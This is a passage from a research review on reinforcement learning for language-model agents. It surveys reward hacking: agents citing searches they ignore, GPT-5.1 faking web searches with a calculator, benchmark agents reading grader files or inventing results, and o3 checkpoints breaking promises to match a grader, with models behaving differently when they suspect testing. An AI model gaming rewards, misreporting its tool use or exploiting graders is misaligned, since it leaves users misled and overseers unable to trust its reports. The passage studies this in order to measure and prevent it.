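The results in earlier sections give little reason to expect broad transfer. Under some rewards, training on travel planning made the largest model worse at factual questions. Training on Sokoban did not help on Frozen Lake, and training a model to write prompts for small games had mixed effects on household tasks.

Transfer seems most likely when the new task contains a step that the agent has practised. Finding a relevant passage in a novel resembles finding one in a codebase, and repairing one piece of software resembles repairing another. Recalling which singer is associated with a perfume has little in common with debugging a program. Better recall might still help a coding agent that fails because it can't remember how a function works, but not one that fails because it plans badly.

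The links that these studies tested directly are as follows:

| What training rewarded | Other recall tests | Mathematics | Questions about code | Code or tool tasks checked by a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct facts from the weights | Gains on most question sets, little on SimpleQA | One test, with a gain under only one prompt | Not tested | Not tested |
| The right memorised passage | Gain on further articles from the same collection | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
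| Correct answers with fewer searches | Gains on other factual questions | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Finding the right stored records | Gains on several sets | Not tested | Gain on LongCodeQA | Not tested |
| Completing tasks while keeping notes | Not tested separately | Not tested | Not tested | Gains on SWE-bench, a small one on Terminal-Bench |

In the last row, the reward is for the task, not for recall. None of these studies tested whether rewarding recall helps an agent write code that passes tests or complete tool tasks.

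### An experiment that would test the missing link

A suitable experiment would need knowledge that matters for the task and that the model could not have learned elsewhere. Researchers could invent a programming library, train a model to memorise its documentation, and write tasks that require the library. Hidden tests would check the programs. Starting from the same memorised documentation, they would compare five versions of the model:

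- one with no further training
- one that imitates correct recitations of the documentation
- one that earns reward for recalling the right passage
- one that earns reward only when its programs pass the tests
- one that first earns reward for recall and then for passing tests

The four trained versions should generate the same number of tokens in training, so that recall doesn't look useful just because it added practice. The fifth version matters because recall training might not improve programs much immediately but could still make later training easier. Even a small rise in the initial success rate would give GRPO more informative groups.

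Before comparing the rewards, researchers should put the correct documentation directly into the prompt. If this raised success from 20% to 50%, better recall could yield up to about 30 percentage points. If it made no difference, something other than recall would be limiting the model, and researchers could infer little about other tasks from a failure of recall training.

The transfer tests should also include programs that don't need the library. A gain only on library tasks would mean the model had learned to use particular knowledge, while a gain on both would suggest a more general improvement. People or a reliable judge should check the content of the recalled passages separately from their wording, to avoid mistaking a change in wording for better recall.

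The test set would have to be fairly large. With 500 tasks and a success rate near 30%, the difference between two independently tested models has a standard error of about 2.9 points. With 2,000 tasks, it would be about 1.4. These figures exclude variation between training runs, so each version would also need to be trained with several random seeds.

Finally, the researchers should change a few of the library's functions, then give the agent some tasks and a tool for looking up the documentation. An agent that consults the tool could discover the changes, but one that has learned to trust its memory might write programs for the old version, even if it scored better on every recall test.

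## Reward hacking in tests and in deployed systems

An agent that already knows an answer may still search for it, because searching can help earn reward. This kind of reward hacking is hard to notice when the answers are good. Benchmarks and records of released models give some idea of how often larger systems exploit their rewards, though they seldom show which reward caused the behaviour.

### Searches that do not affect the answer

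Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, describe what they call tool-call hacking. An agent earns high reward by making well-formed calls and giving correct answers, but its reasoning does not depend on what the calls return. If someone replaced the search results, the agent would reason and answer as before. The researchers consider search tools especially vulnerable because a failed program usually produces a visible error, while ignoring a retrieved passage produces none.

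Their method, PoU, gives every retrieved passage an identifier. After each tool result, the agent must state whether it was helpful and, if so, cite the passages it used. The reward is the average of three scores:

- The citation score is 1 for each step with a consistent verdict and valid citations and −1 for any other step, averaged over the rollout.
- The evidence score measures how the agent's verdict changes when the software alters the evidence.
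- The answer score combines correctness with support from the cited passages, and gives more weight to correctness as the agent improves.

To compute the evidence score, the software picks one step per rollout. If the agent called the result helpful, the software replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and measures how far the probability of a "helpful" verdict falls. A fall from 90% to 20% gives a reward of 0.7. If the agent called the result unhelpful, the software inserts a passage that looks relevant and rewards the agent if that probability rises.

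This tests only the agent's verdict on which passages are relevant, so an agent could learn to judge relevance well and still answer from memory. The support score has the same weakness, because the judge model checks only whether the cited passages agree with the answer.

The table shows the consequences, assuming an evidence score of 0.7 for rollouts with a search and zero for those without one. The answer score is 80% correctness and 20% support.

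| Behaviour | Citation | Evidence | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the correct answer in a passage and cites it | 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Knows the answer, searches anyway and cites a passage that agrees | 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Gives a wrong answer that the cited passage supports | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| Gives the correct answer from memory without searching | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.27 |

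The agent therefore earns the same reward whether it bases its answer on the evidence or chooses an answer first and then finds a passage that agrees with it. The reward also discourages answering from memory, which may be acceptable for a research agent whose users want sources. To test directly whether the agent uses the evidence, researchers could replace the cited passage with one that supports a different answer and check whether the agent's answer changes.

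Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward and gave it four tools: web search, a browser, a search of local documents and a knowledge graph. They compared it with DeepResearcher+, an existing agent that they retrained with the same tools and a reward only for format and correct answers. On seven question sets, a judge model accepted 4.2 to 10.6 percentage points more of the PoU agent's answers than of DeepResearcher+'s. The PoU agent had first been trained to imitate GPT-5 transcripts, but after that stage alone it scored well below DeepResearcher+, so the later training contributed to its lead.

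DeepResearcher+ used web search for 94.6% of its calls and opened pages for only 3.2%, while the PoU agent spread its calls more evenly. This is indirect evidence at best, since an agent can read every result carefully and still prefer one tool. When the researchers added an irrelevant tool to a biomedical test, the PoU agent's score fell from 45.6% to 43.9%, and the original DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9% to 31.8%.

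The most direct evidence of tool-call hacking is an example in which the researchers replaced a search result with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information it needed, while the PoU agent marked the result unhelpful and decided to try another tool. The researchers report the same contrast across many queries but do not give the rates.

### A calculator presented as a search

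GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this calculator hacking and classifies it as reward hacking. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that the model had learned to invoke search superficially, which suggests that training had rewarded the appearance of a search, whether or not the model looked anything up.

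The behaviour does not quite fit the definition of tool-call hacking, because the model may well have used the number the calculation returned. But the model gave the false impression that it had consulted a source.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes a way to find such behaviour before a model is released. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last response and has the new model write a replacement. An automated audit then looks for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model estimates how common each kind is. The researchers applied the method to GPT-5.1 after its release and found that the audit would have revealed calculator hacking beforehand.

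A study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 identified only one new kind of misalignment, calculator hacking. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It therefore provides little evidence about long programming tasks, which offer many more opportunities for reward hacking than ordinary chat.

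Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour that OpenAI measured in these models. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 responses, or about one in 310, so the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was probably higher than that.

Calculator hacking became much rarer in later models but did not disappear. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 1.6% of production traffic, significantly less often than GPT-5.1. That figure covers several kinds of deception, including false claims about tools. Williams and colleagues later measured calculator hacking alone at 11.0 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2.

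OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behaviour as using a calculator tool to avoid citations. From its simulations, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.4 was unlikely to cause very significant increases in misaligned behaviour, especially in the most concerning categories. But calculator hacking then occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses, three times the rate for GPT-5.2 and 21 times the researchers' forecast of 1.7, which they had revised after the release but before looking at the results. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real system. The method could detect the behaviour when it was common but badly underestimated it when it was rare.

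Outside researchers can use a similar method without access to private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.1 write new final responses to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Calculator hacking appeared about as often as in real use. The original conversations were with much older models, so GPT-5.1 had not simply copied the behaviour from earlier turns. Across several models, however, WildChat predicted rates poorly for the six behaviours most closely tied to tools and long tasks, including calculator hacking.

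### Tasks that leave room for shortcuts

Benchmarks can measure reward hacking in the programming tasks that the ChatGPT sample left out. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models released in 2024 and 2025 on tasks that could be solved honestly but also allowed shortcuts. The agents had to build a data-processing pipeline, investigate faults recorded in log files, speed up a program or reconstruct data spread across several files. Each kind of task had six steps, and the agents could run commands, write Python code and edit files.

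A grader outside the agent's environment recomputes the correct result on hidden data. A separate program checks the record of the agent's actions for exploits, such as taking answers from the grader's files, inventing intermediate results to skip work, or changing what the grader measures. A run can therefore produce the correct result and still contain an exploit.

The table gives the share of runs with an exploit for nine of the models.

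| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The harder tasks had the same shortcuts, but solving one without them typically took 23 tool calls, compared with 12 for a standard task. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, although the individual increases are too small to be reliable for models that started at zero. When Thaman linked steps into longer chains, exploits became much more common once a chain included a fifth step, the first whose result the agent cannot check for itself.

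Some of the exploits in these figures may not be attempts to cheat. The instructions do not mention the grader's files or forbid the agent from reading them, so an agent that finds an answer there may treat it as ordinary information. Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut would save time. A monitor that looked only for such justifications would miss the other 28%.

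Thaman also ran the tasks in a hardened environment, with stricter checks on each step, protected grading files and less access to other files. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the agents could evidently complete most of the tasks without exploits.

Closing loopholes in a test does not change the model, which might still exploit the next one it finds. Closing them in the training environment could make the model less likely to exploit them, because training does not reinforce an exploit that earns no reward. In the knowledge-graph experiments, closing the loophole in the retrieval reward prevented the early collapse.

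### What sibling models can show

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and original training data, but V3 then learned mainly by imitating examples, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning alone. Thaman found exploits in 0.6% of V3's runs (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and 13.9% of R1-Zero's (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero had the higher rate on all four kinds of task.

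The gap is too large to be chance, but reinforcement learning is not the only possible cause. V3 may have learned from its training examples to follow instructions and respect the limits of a task, and R1-Zero may exploit more because it wasn't trained on those examples. R1-Zero also reasons at length before acting, which may give it more opportunities to notice a shortcut. Even if reinforcement learning is responsible, the cause could be the outcome reward, loopholes in the training tasks or simply the amount of training, and this comparison can't distinguish between them. Testing the two models on more tasks wouldn't settle the question, because it would still compare only one pair of models.

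Comparisons within other companies show a similar pattern. OpenAI's exploit rates range from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, which relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, but these models also differ in many other ways. The two Claude 4.5 models were also trained partly with reinforcement learning and had no exploits on standard tasks, so reinforcement learning does not inevitably make exploits common.

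The lowest rates are less precise than they look. With ten instances of each kind of task, one exploit should make up more than 1% of a model's runs on that kind, even if each step counts separately. But V3's reported rates on the four kinds of task are between 0.4% and 0.8%. This discrepancy is too small to explain the gap between V3 and R1-Zero.

These percentages don't predict how often a model will exploit its tasks in ordinary use, because the benchmark deliberately uses tasks with shortcuts. Models may also behave differently when they expect to be graded. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in 76% of its responses on a set of reward-hacking tests, but in only 0.12% of its responses to ChatGPT users.

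### What a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies successive checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3, which avoids many of the differences between sibling models. It measures reward-seeking, the extent to which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Reward hacking refers only to behaviour, so a model can do it out of habit, with no concept of a grader.

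Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developers intend, because a model that aims for a high grade then behaves the same as one that follows the developers' intent. One test distinguishes them by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Both copies then attempt the same task, and the difference in their behaviour shows whether they follow the grader or the leadership.

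Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but the model might not treat it as true or might recognise the test. In one example, GPT-5.5 identified a conflict between the grader's preference and the user's, concluded that this was a test and followed the user's.

In one of the tasks, the model can finish a programming job only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

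| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke promises at about the higher rate before reading the documents, so the documents did not teach it this behavior. But it mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though its leadership supposedly preferred a finished task.

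Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences in coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. When the documents instead set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, its behaviour changed comparatively little over training. This control matters because a late checkpoint that was merely better at absorbing documents should have become more sensitive to every authority.

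The checkpoints came from a single capabilities-focused run with no safety training, so the results do not describe the released o3. The trend also varied across evaluations. In separate work, OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how tasks were rewarded or graded as some training of this kind progressed.

A further experiment comes closer to showing a cause. The researchers compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version deliberately trained to reward hack. This training increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. The experiment does not show how much reward-seeking results from ordinary training, in which exploits may succeed only occasionally.

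### Whether varied training helps

Developers often train on more varied tasks to stop a model from learning habits that work only in one environment. Højmark and colleagues expect this to work poorly against reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards succeeds in many environments.

A simplified example shows why variety might even favour it. A training run has 10,000 rollouts. In each environment, a specialised habit raises the reward by 0.2 but is useless elsewhere, while trying to predict the grader raises the reward by 0.1 everywhere. As a rough measure of how strongly training reinforces a habit, multiply its gain by the number of rollouts in which it helps:

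| Number of environments | Each specialised habit | Predicting the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 × 0.2 = 2,000 | 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 | 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000 |

With the same amount of training, the general strategy goes from receiving half as much reinforcement as a specialised habit to receiving five times as much. This assumes that the model tries each habit equally often and that predicting one grader is good practice for predicting the others. If graders had little in common, the general strategy's advantage would be smaller.

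Doing what the developers intend is also a general strategy, so training on varied environments does not by itself favour reward-seeking. Flawed graders do. Suppose a run has 100 environments, and in five of them an exploit earns 1 while the intended behaviour earns 0.5. In the other 95, the intended behaviour earns the most, so both strategies do equally well. The reward-seeker's average reward is then higher by 5 × 0.5 ÷ 100 = 0.025. Adding 100 environments with accurate graders halves this lead but does not reverse it. The reward-seeker does worse only if it mispredicts a grader or if predicting the grader lowers its reward in some other way, and further training tends to correct the mispredictions.

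Variety can still help against narrower problems. For example, an agent that has learned to search whenever it sees a particular label should lose the habit if the label also appears on many tasks where searching does not help. Repairing the five flawed graders would do more against reward-seeking than adding 100 accurate ones, because it would remove the advantage of reward-seeking entirely.

The o3 experiment followed one run and did not change the mix of tasks, so it does not test the effect of variety. To test this, researchers could train some copies of a model on 10 kinds of environment and others on 100, with the same total computation and the same share of flawed graders, and then measure reward-seeking in each.

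Even with a perfect grader, the developers would be unsure what the model had learned. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalising bad behaviour may only change a model's beliefs about what earns reward in that setting. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise 9% of the time when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so anyone who tested it only in that condition would have found it fairly trustworthy.
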